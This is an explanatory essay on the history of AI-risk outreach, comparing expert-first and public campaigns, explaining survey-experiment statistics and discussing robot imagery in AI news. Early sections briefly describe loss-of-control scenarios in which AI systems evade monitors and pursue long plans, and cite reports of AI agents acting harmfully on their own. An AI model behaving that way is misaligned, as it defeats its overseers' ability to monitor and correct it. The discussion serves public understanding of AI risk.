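# Outreach on AI risk: experts first or the general public, and what robot imagery and framing do

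## The two outreach strategies and the terms needed to compare them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who worry about it have disagreed since the early 2000s about whom to tell. Some wanted to persuade researchers and officials first, partly because they feared that journalists would illustrate the story with a killer robot and make the subject look silly. Others wanted to persuade voters. Both camps relied on assumptions about how audiences react to messages and pictures, and social scientists can test some of those assumptions. Understanding these tests requires a few terms from communication research and statistics.

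### What the warning is about

In one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked language models the same question, so the wording has become somewhat standard. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering paper, adds to these outcomes a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from.

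Researchers' greatest worries about AI often involve loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, uses that term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme sacrifice, or never. The systems, which need not be robots, would need the ability to undermine control, for instance by evading monitors and carrying out long plans. They would also need a tendency to use that ability, which could come from a person's instructions or from misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. And people would have to deploy them in an important setting, such as a power grid, a financial system or a cloud computing platform. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people might also cause loss of control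 deliberately, by releasing highly autonomous systems.

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some think extinction is plausible; others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 the safety report judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. By September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) had repeated that judgement and described recent cases of AI agents acting harmfully on their own. It also described a second route to catastrophe, in which people use powerful AI as a weapon. Insiders call the probability of catastrophe "p(doom)". The estimates Axios collected include 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton called such figures wild guesses. They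 are also hard to compare, because "doom" means extinction to some people and a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others. Campaigners therefore have no agreed probability to cite, and much depends on how they word and present the risk.

### Whom to tell

Respectability-first outreach means persuading researchers, officials and other elites before, or instead of, the general public. The safety report is an example. It was written for policymakers, and its advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations. It mentions extinction as an outcome to which "some experts give credence", in a section mostly about capabilities and test results. Much of the report's purpose is to give officials a document they can cite in a meeting without embarrassment.

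Mass-public outreach means addressing ordinary voters through news, video, books, advertising or protest. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside the London offices of Google DeepMind, a leading AI company. He explained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that he wanted immediate attention and had found a small one-day protest too easy to ignore. The strike counts as mass-public outreach rather than elite persuasion, even though it targeted a company, because the pressure was supposed to come from people seeing it.

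These strategies are the ends of a range, and some outreach falls between them, such as a professor's popular book or testimony at a televised hearing. One organisation can also do both. Joseph Miller, who leads the protest group PauseAI UK, gave Transformer the example of the British campaign against slavery, which lobbied lawmakers while building popular support. Someone could also consistently think that experts were the right audience in 2010 and voters the right audience in 2026.

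The choice of audience is also separate from the choice of tone, though people on both sides tend to confuse the two. Someone can address millions of voters in the style of a public-health leaflet, or show a cabinet minister a film clip of murderous machines. Evidence that lurid pictures backfire would therefore count against speaking to the public only if public campaigns cannot avoid such pictures, for instance because news editors choose the illustrations.

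The strategies also depend on different conditions. Respectability-first outreach works if experts are persuaded, officials listen to them, and officials then act without much pressure from voters. Mass-public outreach needs voters both to believe the warning and to care about it. Salience is pollsters' term for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter may favour strict regulation of AI and still choose a candidate entirely on the price of food, so high support in a poll is weak evidence of high salience. A campaign that raises salience could also cause polarisation, the sorting of opinion into opposed camps, often along party lines.

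### Frames in words and in pictures

Communication researchers call the slant of a presentation its frame. The definition most of them start from is Robert Entman's, which Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, quote: a communicator selects some aspects of reality and makes them stand out in a text so as to "promote a particular problem definition, causal interpretation, moral evaluation, and/or treatment recommendation". (Entman's own word for standing out is "salient", which there describes prominence in a text and has nothing to do with voters' priorities.)

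A hypothetical case illustrates the parts of the definition. Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's appointment records. One journalist describes a technology that its makers can no longer control, blames the push to build ever more autonomous systems, calls the makers reckless and quotes someone who wants development halted. Another describes a vendor that skipped its tests to save money, calls it negligent and quotes a lawyer on liability. Even if both articles contained the same facts, readers would see AI as the problem after reading the first and the vendor as the problem after reading the second.

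Pictures can also carry frames. Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2015), in *A Clearer Picture*, describe images as attention-grabbing and emotionally stronger than text, and text as having a clear structure for working out who did what to whom, and why. Geise and Maubach, in *Catch me if you can*, write that images lack an explicit propositional syntax. This means a photograph has no equivalent of "if", "not" or "probably". A writer can state that some researchers think extinction is possible and others do not, but an illustrator who draws a metal skull cannot add that others disagree. A viewer may take the skull as a prediction, a joke or decoration.

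Most news combines pictures and words, so researchers also need to know how the two work together. They call a pair congruent when both carry the same frame and incongruent when they carry different ones. Powell and colleagues built both kinds from war reporting by pairing texts about the duty to protect victims, or about the risks of intervening, with photographs of either victims or militants. They crossed every text with every kind of photograph to separate the picture's influence from the text's. They also showed other participants only a picture or only a text, to measure how strongly each works alone. For AI, a film villain above a warning of extinction is a congruent pair, while the same villain above a dry piece on software testing is incongruent. Results from one pair may not apply to the other. Geise and Xu (2025) observe in *Effects of Visual Framing in Multimodal Media Environments*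 that scholars long neglected visuals, even though the standard definitions of a frame include them.

### Four claims about robot pictures

Complaints about robot imagery (pictures of humanoid robots, film villains included, that illustrate AI) usually arrive as a single grievance. They contain at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Robot pictures are common in material about AI.
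2. They change what readers believe AI is or can do.
3. They make readers dismiss arguments about AI safety.
4. They change how much readers support particular policies.

Content analysis, the systematic counting of what a sample of articles or pictures contains, can measure how common the pictures are. Better Images of AI (2023), a non-profit collaboration that produces alternative illustrations, asserts in its guide that a familiar set of stock images dominates everything from book covers to news stories to policy reports. A count of newspaper pictures would test only part of that claim. The percentage also depends on the denominator. If 1,000 articles about AI include 400 with a picture, and 100 of those pictures show robots, then robots appear in 25% of the illustrated articles and 10% of all the articles.

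The guide's main objection is to what the images lead people to believe. It says that a mechanical brain sets unrealistic expectations of AI and that a sentient robot hides the people accountable for a system. In Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher compares a robot above a story on language models to a photograph of a pear above a story on apples. The picture plainly doesn't match the subject, but readers may treat it as decoration and not be misled. To find out, an experimenter has to show different pictures to comparable readers and then ask what they think the technology is.

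The worry that robot pictures amuse readers and lead them to dismiss safety arguments matters most to respectability-first outreach. Better Images of AI (2023) raised a different worry in a short notice published a month after the guide, warning that such pictures may "sow fear". Fear could have nearly the opposite effect, because a frightened reader might take a warning about AI more seriously. The same picture could amuse some readers and frighten others. A proper test holds the safety argument constant, varies the picture and asks readers how credible they find the argument. Advocates of the respectability-first approach worried chiefly about losing researchers and officials, so a sample of ordinary adults is at best indirect evidence of how those groups would react.

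People's support for policy may not match their other reactions to a message. A reader may find the robot image ridiculous and still want AI companies to test their products, or believe the warning but not trust the government to act on it. Any claim about support should also name the policy, since banning AI, paying for research on it and requiring safety tests are very different proposals.

### How to read the experiments

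Most of the relevant evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different texts or pictures and then ask everyone the same questions. Suppose 800 people read about AI. Half get a neutral text and half a warning; half see a photograph of a data centre and half a robot. That makes four groups of 200. Everyone then rates their support for regulating AI from 0 to 100. The average scores, all invented, are these:

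| | Data-centre photograph | Robot picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| Warning text | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | |

Random assignment means that chance alone decides which group each person joins. This spreads older people, Republicans, science-fiction fans and people with unmeasured traits roughly evenly across the four groups. If the groups' scores then differ by more than chance would produce, the text or the picture caused the difference. Random sampling makes the 800 people resemble the population they came from, and a study can use either method without the other.

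A main effect is the average effect of one factor, ignoring the other. Here the warning has a main effect of 6 points (58 minus 52). The robot has a main effect of zero because it raises support by 4 points beside the neutral text and lowers it by 4 beside the warning. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the other, and its size here is the difference between +4 and −4, or 8 points. This looks like the pattern that respectability-first advocates feared, in which an illustration weakens a good argument, but a support scale doesn't measure whether readers dismissed the argument or gave lower support for some other reason.

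Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If individual scores within each group have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 points, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points for each main effect and about 5.5 for the interaction. To measure the interaction as precisely as the main effects, the researchers would need about 3,200 people instead of 800. Small studies that find no interaction often had too few participants to detect one.

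A gap of 6 points on one scale is hard to compare with a gap of half a point on another, so researchers convert both to standardised effect sizes. The most common, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The warning's d is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who read the warning supports regulation more strongly than about 62% of the people who did not read it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Some papers instead report partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains, after excluding the variation explained by the other factors. It is about 0.02 for the warning and about 0.01 for the interaction.

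A non-significant result, such as the robot's main effect of zero, can mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. A Bayes factor helps distinguish these by measuring how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Suppose we compare "the robot has no average effect" with "the robot has some effect, up or down, typically of about 4 points". With these invented data, the Bayes factor is 3 in favour of no effect, so a reader who began with even odds should now think no effect three times as likely as the alternative. If the alternative had been effects of around 10 points, the Bayes factor would have been about 7, because the data would have fit that hypothesis less well. Readers therefore need to know which hypothesis the researchers compared with "no effect" to interpret a Bayes factor.

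Some evidence on outreach comes from a simpler design, the before-and-after survey. Suppose 300 people score an average of 50 on support for regulation, watch a documentary about AI, and score 57 a week later. The documentary may have raised their support, but so may news of an AI accident that week. People may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, or the least interested viewers may have skipped the second survey. Researchers can't separate these explanations without a control group, meaning similar people who answer both surveys without seeing the film. If a randomly assigned control group had gone from 50 to 55 over the same week, the best estimate of the documentary's effect would be 2 points instead of 7.

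Surveying people before and after they read a message is good practice when it is combined with random assignment. Geise and Maubach surveyed 143 participants before and after they read news about animal welfare, and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of the coverage, so events outside the study would have affected both groups alike. The design has a limit that recurs in research on messages. When every participant reads some version, researchers can compare the versions with each other but cannot compare either one with reading nothing.

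## Winning over researchers first, 2000 to 2017

Two small organisations did much of the early work on existential risk from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. He originally wanted to build a powerful AI quickly, because he assumed a smarter machine would also be more moral. He changed his mind, and from about 2003 the institute worked on making such a machine safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005.

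The subject had awkward origins. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes a 1990s online discussion group whose members hoped to abolish death and colonise the universe. Bostrom was an active participant. According to Khatchadourian, he became influential by applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that might otherwise never have left a "half-crazy Internet ecosystem".

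### The Singularity Institute cuts its outreach

Yudkowsky began by taking his case straight to the public. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute by 2012, described the results in the outreach part of its *2013 in Review*. (The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.) Some helpful people came forward, but the appeals mostly attracted people interested in future technology. When Yudkowsky gave them basic arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, their replies resembled free association. So he wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking and a Harry Potter fan novel about rationality. Muehlhauser thought people who enjoyed these were more likely to do something useful once they heard about AI risk.

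Supporters also worried about the institute's image. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticised how the institute presented itself. Its author wrote in a 2014 note that the post relied on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute, but that its concerns were still legitimate.

Muehlhauser's 2012 series *AI Risk and Opportunity* included a list of strategic problems to investigate, one of which was whether publicity could ever hurt the cause. He was surer about approaching researchers. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, from the same year, proposed private conversations and introductory papers for people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at most intellectual tasks. He wanted to concentrate on highly competent researchers doing relevant work, and named three,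 including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

The following April, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced its clearest decision about outreach, which was to put less effort into reaching the public and more into mathematics. It said that more outreach might not achieve much, and that FHI and a new centre at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), were already doing it with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". Neither reason implies that talking to the public does harm. MIRI had also just sold the Singularity Summit, its annual conference and, until then, its main form of outreach. Muehlhauser later wrote that MIRI would have kept running the event if the sale had fallen through.

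MIRI turned to mathematics partly to gain academic standing. It complained that its work on strategy failed to interest academics because the work was speculative, crossed disciplines and rested on assumptions that other researchers might not share. A mathematician could enjoy a clearly stated problem without believing that AI was dangerous. MIRI's example was Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, who commented on a draft result within hours of it appearing online. The research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) also lists four papers aimed at journals, two of them published, and four chapters in a peer-reviewed book.

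In an October 2013 conversation, published as a transcript by MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky said he was gathering people to do research, rather than people who would influence someone else. He had little hope of handing safety results to a careless AI project at the last minute. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the critics in the room, replied that building safety in from the beginning would require the least technical work, but that persuading developers to do so would take much more outreach. "Researchers first" therefore covered two plans, recruiting a few people to solve the problem and persuading AI developers not to cause it.

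Some of the evidence that public appeals didn't work comes from Muehlhauser's review of 2013. It covers talks to audiences of roughly 15 to 50 people at universities and technology companies, and two events in the San Francisco area for about 65 and 75 people, most of them close friends of MIRI. He invited several major journalists to each event, but no major story followed. The only talks he could connect to donations were those at a gathering of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good. He blamed "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what listeners already believe and the conclusion. When he asked people who had started to donate or do research how they first came across MIRI's circle, they named the Harry Potter novel most often.

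These are one director's impressions of a few small efforts, as he partly acknowledged. Asking only the people who became useful reveals little about how many others each method reached but failed to persuade. A talk to 40 people at Stanford is also weak evidence about mass communication.

In *MIRI strategy*, a LessWrong discussion from the same year, a contributor urged MIRI to make a plain-English pamphlet or video its top priority. The contributor argued that a convincing explanation could reach a million people, while a new mathematical finding would add only one theorem. Muehlhauser answered that MIRI had tried a four-page pamphlet and "it accomplished nothing". He guessed that a charity digging wells in Africa could win five useful supporters with 1,000 pamphlets and that MIRI would need 100,000 to win as many. The contributor reasonably objected that one failed pamphlet does not show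 that every pamphlet will fail.

Other people in the thread cared more about academics. One wanted to bring senior researchers on board so that junior ones could do MIRI's kind of work "without ruining their careers", and said the next step was not to popularise the ideas to a mass audience. Another commenter defended crude popular fears, arguing that people who jump from AI to robots to a robot revolution may have the details wrong and still be right that AI is dangerous.

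### The publicity of 2014

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September. Muehlhauser had planned to help promote it, and had classed this as "outreach to researchers" because the book was a scholarly monograph, but it became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and Bill Gates recommended the book. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could "spell the end of the human race". Oxford later claimed sales of more than 250,000 copies and an online audience of over seven million in its submission to the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, which gives universities credit for such claims.

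Some years after the book came out, Bostrom told Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that one aim had been to draw more attention to the risk and another was to break the problem into pieces that academics could research. He said he had not really had a target audience in mind, apart from "an earlier version of myself", and he didn't present the book as a plan to reach elites.

People kept bringing up film robots when they discussed the book. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) begins by telling readers that the end might come from a machine that wants more paper clips, not from an evil robot overlord. The Oxford Martin School, which housed Bostrom's institute, mentioned *The Terminator* in the first sentence of its introduction to *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom's wife teased him about the Terminator too. In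 *A Difficult Topic*, an essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2015) wrote that people tend to fit any complex new idea into a familiar cliché, and that "for some bizarre reason" many of them wanted to discuss science fiction whenever the future of machine intelligence came up.

The publicity did not win over the researchers. Khatchadourian found that the people who denied there was a problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI research institute in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Khatchadourian partly blamed this on the argument having taken place in blogs and the popular press instead of peer-reviewed journals, with both sides coming out as caricatures.

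### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new organisation led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, tried a different setting. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it brought about 80 people to a beach hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the scientific organisers, including all three founders of DeepMind (Legg among them), Google's director of research Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Musk also attended, along with economists and lawyers.

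The organisers admitted no journalists and agreed not to share anyone's statements without permission. Their stated reason was "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions". They didn't mention robot pictures or ridicule, though a professor might speak more freely about superintelligence without a reporter present. The programme started with familiar topics, in overview talks and then a session on jobs and the economy. The organisers left questions about whether machines would have goals until a session late on the second full day, called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and soon far exceeds human ability.

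The main public product was an open letter, which FLI released on Sunday 11 January. According to *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), the letter argued that rapid progress made it timely to research how to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. It mentioned "potential pitfalls" and called for research on topics including autonomous weapons, liability for self-driving cars and the loss of control over AI systems. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, including Hawking's fellow advisers to CSER and the president of the main American association of AI researchers. Someone sceptical about extinction risk could comfortably sign such a letter, which helps explain the long list of names but also means that a signature was weak evidence of alarm.

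Press reports varied a good deal:

- AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) had a headline that FLI could have written, and kept close to the letter's wording.
- BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* summarised the letter fairly, then used the subheading "Rampant AI" and brought back Hawking's remark about the end of the human race.
- The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* described an attempt to "combat the dangers" of the technology.
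- ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* told readers that the signatories wanted "society-friendly robots".
- Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, opened with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", albeit one that was decades away.

Tegmark was unhappy with the result. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, another essay for Edge, Tegmark (2015) wrote that many journalists seemed unable to publish an article on AI "without a picture of a gun-toting robot". He invited readers to look at the letter and wonder how the media could, within a day, have called it "apocalyptic" and a warning of a "robot uprising". His remark about pictures is an impression, and the next section covers researchers who did count. Scaremongering was only the first of eight views that he thought were drowning out a sober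 research agenda. Several of the others were dismissals, such as the claim that human-level AI is impossible or will not arrive in our lifetime.

The organisers were partly responsible for the problem. Hawking's and Musk's names made the letter news, and reporters naturally looked up what the two men had said before. The sentence about the end of the human race was Hawking's own, although he shared the complaint about coverage. The Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* records that in October 2015 he agreed with a questioner that "media often misrepresent what is actually said" and explained that the real risk was competence, not malice.

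Lurid coverage doesn't seem to have driven researchers away. *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015) reports that essentially everyone at the conference had signed the letter by the end, so the headlines came too late to deter them. Thousands more eventually signed. Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants, nearly 300 groups applied, and in July FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 of them. Conn was writing FLI's own newsletter, and grant money attracts applicants regardless of press coverage. Still, if embarrassment about robots had very strongly deterred researchers, so many applications would be surprising. FLI also listed the BBC, The Independent and CNET (Statt's employer) among its sample coverage without complaint.

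### The case for experts first

AI researchers would have to carry out any safety measures, so losing their goodwill would hurt safety efforts. Bostrom put this most clearly in his interview with Fitch. He said that if AI developers felt they were being painted as villains, they might "close rank" and deny any risk to avoid giving "ammunition to the fear-mongers", which would make dialogue impossible. He said this had not happened. He gave the interview some years after *Superintelligence*, so it is better evidence of his views at the time of the interview than of his reasons for writing the book. His argument is also mostly about blame, so it applies more to a campaign's tone than to its choice of audience.

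Ridicule was a more immediate problem, since it was already coming from Etzioni and others. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, offered an explanation that applies to any talk of extinction in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016). He argued that people tend to overreact to unlikely disasters, but when a catastrophe is bigger than anything they have seen, they round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible". The few who take it seriously end up "isolated and alienated". People also tend to ignore a danger they believe they can do nothing about, and repeating how serious it is won't help. Sandman included an AI takeover among his examples, but he drew on general research on risk and had not tested messages about AI. If he was right, removing the robot picture would have solved only a small part of the problem.

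Some people feared that a frightened public would demand bad laws. Zach Freitas-Groff, who then wrote as Zach Groff, collected this argument and several others in August 2017 after asking on his blog whether AI safety needed public outreach. His *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* reports two linked worries. Regulation might restrict conscientious developers and leave the field to worse ones. And without knowing how to make an advanced AI safe, nobody knew what the law should require. His correspondents told him that working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900. This was probably the strongest argument for waiting, but unlike the fear of ridicule, it would weaken as soon as researchers had specific measures to propose.

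A bad first impression might also be hard to undo. Sandman recounts a small example from 2016, when the Global Priorities Project, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a report that borrowed a figure of 0.1% for the yearly chance of human extinction. The economists who first used the number had only assumed it for a model. The group presented it as an estimate in a large pull-quote, and The Atlantic reported that a typical person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash. After a blogger objected, the group published a correction and the magazine revised its article, but the magazine's added note got the number wrong again.

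That episode is poor evidence for going through experts, because experts made the mistake in a sober report and a serious magazine spread it. Reputations could also recover faster than the argument implies. The Singularity Institute dropped its science-fiction name in early 2013, and within two years Yudkowsky was on a panel with Legg at a conference that researchers from Google, Microsoft and DeepMind had helped organise.

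### How strong the norm against public outreach was

The bluntest statement from the period comes from Freitas-Groff, who wrote that the "predominant view" among people working on AI safety was that only research was useful for now, and that "even outreach to elites should wait". He disagreed with this view, which goes further than respectability-first outreach, since that involves talking to officials. His account is one blogger's summary of a field, based partly on the answers he received.

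Freitas-Groff accepted some of those answers, conceding that outreach directly about superintelligence might not help. But he saw policies already worth pursuing, such as coordination among the main developers and rules for autonomous weapons. He did not believe that winning public support would backfire. He argued that polarisation was an inevitable result only of confrontational outreach, not of "careful, friendly public outreach". He thought the benefits might outweigh the harm even if some people explained the subject badly or opinion did polarise.

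He had no data for this, and neither did the people he was answering. The Puerto Rico letter offers some evidence about one step in his argument. FLI had been about as careful and friendly as a campaigner can be, yet within a day the news coverage included a silly headline about a sociopathic supercomputer. Careful writing clearly could not guarantee careful coverage. But there is little sign that the letter divided the public into hostile camps.

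The leaders of the field also reached out to the public. Before his institute changed its name, Muehlhauser took questions from the public on Reddit and described the institute as "a math research institute plus an advocacy group". Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA Series*, also took questions there after his book came out, as did Tegmark in August 2014, in a session that Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* (2014) lists as covering AI safety among other subjects. At the end of 2013, MIRI was planning to publish something about *Transcendence*, a forthcoming Hollywood film about AI, because the film could "direct many eyeballs" to its work. In June 2015 FLI held a media outreach dinner in San Francisco, and in July it published a second open letter, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By October, Conn wrote, the institute had relaunched its website to bring more public attention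 to AI and other existential risks.

In 2013 the norm looks more like a judgement about where a small budget would do the most good. Freitas-Groff's account suggests it had become stricter by 2017, at least among the people he consulted, though the apparent change could also come from different people answering.

Later writers describe the period differently depending on their aims. Noah Wilson, who argues for mass outreach of the kind that grew after 2022, writes that major social changes did not come about because "a few experts had quiet conversations behind closed doors". He was making a general point about history, but the description fits the Puerto Rico conference well enough, though not Bostrom's bestseller. The Anti-Catastrophe League's *The misfit prodigy* (2025), a history of FHI's rise and closure, instead credits the institute with bringing superintelligent AI to bestseller lists,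 academic study and the headquarters of the United Nations.

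## Robot pictures in news about AI, and the objections to them

Many people share Tegmark's 2015 complaint about pictures of gun-toting robots, but for different reasons. AI safety advocates think the pictures make a serious danger look like fiction. Scholars who study AI's place in society think they exaggerate how far machines act by themselves, hide the people responsible, and carry stereotypes about race and gender. A careful count in German newspapers found far more pictures of people than of robots, although both groups tend to assume that robot pictures are everywhere.

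### The safety advocates' objection

In 2022 skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected some typical complaints. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that everyone in the debate was fed up with reporters illustrating all their coverage of the subject with the Terminator. Harris thought the films had caricatured the worry as machines suddenly turning evil, when the real concern was about goals that don't match ours. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on another podcast that science fiction had done some damage to work on AI risk. If listeners imagine robots that hate people and hunt them down, she argued, they will naturally find the subject absurd.

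These complaints combine a claim about accuracy with a claim about reputation. Anyone can check the accuracy claim by comparing the films with what safety researchers argue. The reputation claim is a prediction about how audiences react, which Yudkowsky and Piper based on experience rather than research.

### The scholars' objection

Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, argue that people in the English-speaking West imagine intelligent machines as white, in both the colour of their plastic and their ethnicity. In April 2020 they searched Google for images of "artificial intelligence", using an anonymous browser so that their search history would not affect the results. Some of the top results, such as stylised brains and circuits, were too abstract to have a race. Two showed White human hands, and two showed white humanoid robots. Results for "artificial intelligence robot" were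 skewed even further towards white. In films, too, White actors play the Terminator, the androids of *Blade Runner* and the robot in *Ex Machina*.

Cave and Dihal offer three explanations for why robots are pictured as White. The first is that the people who make these images are mostly White and treat whiteness as the default. The second is that Western culture has long credited White people with intelligence, professional skill and power, which people also expect of AI. The third is that a White robot servant lets a buyer imagine a life of leisure without the women of colour who now do much of the domestic work. Cave and Dihal acknowledge that these are interpretations, and a handful of search results provides little evidence about which is right.

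Cave and Dihal have firmer evidence that people see race in robots at all. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tinted photographs of one robot to match the skin of White or Black people. Between 53% and 70% of participants identified the robot as the matching race, and only 7% to 20% answered that race did not apply. In a study of online comments about three female androids, the Black and East Asian ones attracted more than twice as many dehumanising remarks as the White one. But neither study tested whether a white robot above a news article changes what readers think about AI or about other people. Cave and Dihal suggest that such pictures could reinforce prejudices about who is intelligent, rank machines above marginalised people, or focus public concern on the jobs of White professionals. *More than Skin Deep* (2021), a reply to their article in the same journal, *Philosophy and Technology*,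 argued that gender matters too and that more diverse casting or hiring would not solve the problem.

### The Better Images of AI guide

Kanta Dihal later wrote the 2023 Better Images of AI guide with Tania Duarte. A British research council funded the project behind it. In 2022 the team held four roundtables with people who use pictures of AI, including journalists, academics and marketers, and four workshops on how to make better pictures. More than 100 experts took part.

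Dihal and Duarte took four principles from these conversations: honesty, humanity, necessity and specificity. Honesty means showing what a system can do and nothing more, so an article on medical AI should not have a humanoid robot with a stethoscope. Humanity means showing the people who build the technology, label its data and use it, instead of showing the technology as a person. Necessity means asking whether the picture has to show AI at all, since an article about AI on farms may need a picture of a farm instead. Specificity means matching the picture to the kind of AI in the article.

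They also list eight things to avoid: white robots, human brains, science fiction references, anything that makes AI look human, falling green code in the style of *The Matrix*, white men in suits, copies of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot hand, and the colour blue. They think blue looks cold and male and encourages viewers to accept whatever is coming.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence that pictures shape belief is weak. Dihal and Duarte say that stock images strongly influence how non-experts understand a subject, and they point to research in which non-experts confused AI with robotics or described it in terms of science fiction. That confusion is real, but films alone could have caused it. A 2016 CBS survey, cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), found that only 19% of respondents had seen none of the AI films it listed, which included *The Terminator*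 and *I, Robot*. For individual motifs, Dihal and Duarte mostly cite scholarly arguments, including Dihal's own article with Cave.

The rest of their support comes from the roundtables. The head of an AI company complained that images of AI are always scary and cut the company off from the people it wants to reach. A Nigerian researcher trying to imagine an illustration for a report on African women in AI could think of nothing "beyond brains and neurons and blue". These remarks are good evidence that professionals find the pictures useless. Dihal and Duarte report no experiment on readers, so their guide does not show whether the pictures mislead anyone.

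### Where the two objections conflict

Safety advocates and Better Images of AI would both like humanoid robots to disappear from articles about software, and both would accept a photograph of a data centre. But they disagree about how the robots affect readers, and evidence for one effect would not support the other. Safety advocates fear that a reader who sees a robot will decide that superintelligence is a fantasy. Better Images of AI has nearly the opposite fear. Dihal and Duarte write that pictures of robots deep in thought feed "unrealistic fears and expectations" of imminent human-like intelligence or superintelligence, and so draw attention away from present harms.

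The honesty principle is also hard to apply to warnings about the future. Dihal and Duarte want pictures that show current abilities "without extrapolating into an unlikely future". Someone who thinks that future is likely has to extrapolate to illustrate it, because the dangerous systems do not exist yet. Under a strict reading of the guide, a campaigner against superintelligence could show the people and companies trying to build it, but not superintelligence itself.

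Dihal and Duarte object that a human-looking machine seems to act of its own free will, which hides the people responsible for it. Safety advocates worry that a system will act in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. These concerns are compatible. If a zoo builds a weak fence and the tiger gets out, the zoo is to blame and the tiger is still dangerous. But an illustrator usually has room for only the executive or the machine, and that choice affects which one readers focus on.

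Some of the guide's claims about the technology are also out of date. Dihal and Duarte call AI systems "highly specialised" and quote a journalism professor who said that a human is always in the loop. By September 2026, Axios was describing AI agents that had acted harmfully on their own. This reporting weakens the argument that it is always a mistake to suggest AI can act independently, though it doesn't make a metal skeleton an accurate picture of a software agent.

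### Why editors keep choosing robots

Many people dislike robot pictures, but editors keep using them for practical reasons. Maggie Mustaklem, the Oxford researcher who compared the pictures to a photograph of a pear above an article on apples, described some of these reasons in her Reuters Institute interview. Most newsrooms rely on stock photographs, and the libraries offer little besides blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code. Writers rarely choose the pictures for their articles because a separate department handles illustration, and everybody is on deadline. Mustaklem's interviewer, Marina Adami, admitted using such images in her own articles about AI, since the alternatives are mostly company logos and screenshots of chatbots.

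Better stock libraries help only a little. Mustaklem praised Better Images of AI, but when a healthcare client of hers needed illustrations, none of its graphics suited the subject. She thought authors should help choose the pictures, or at least be asked for keywords.

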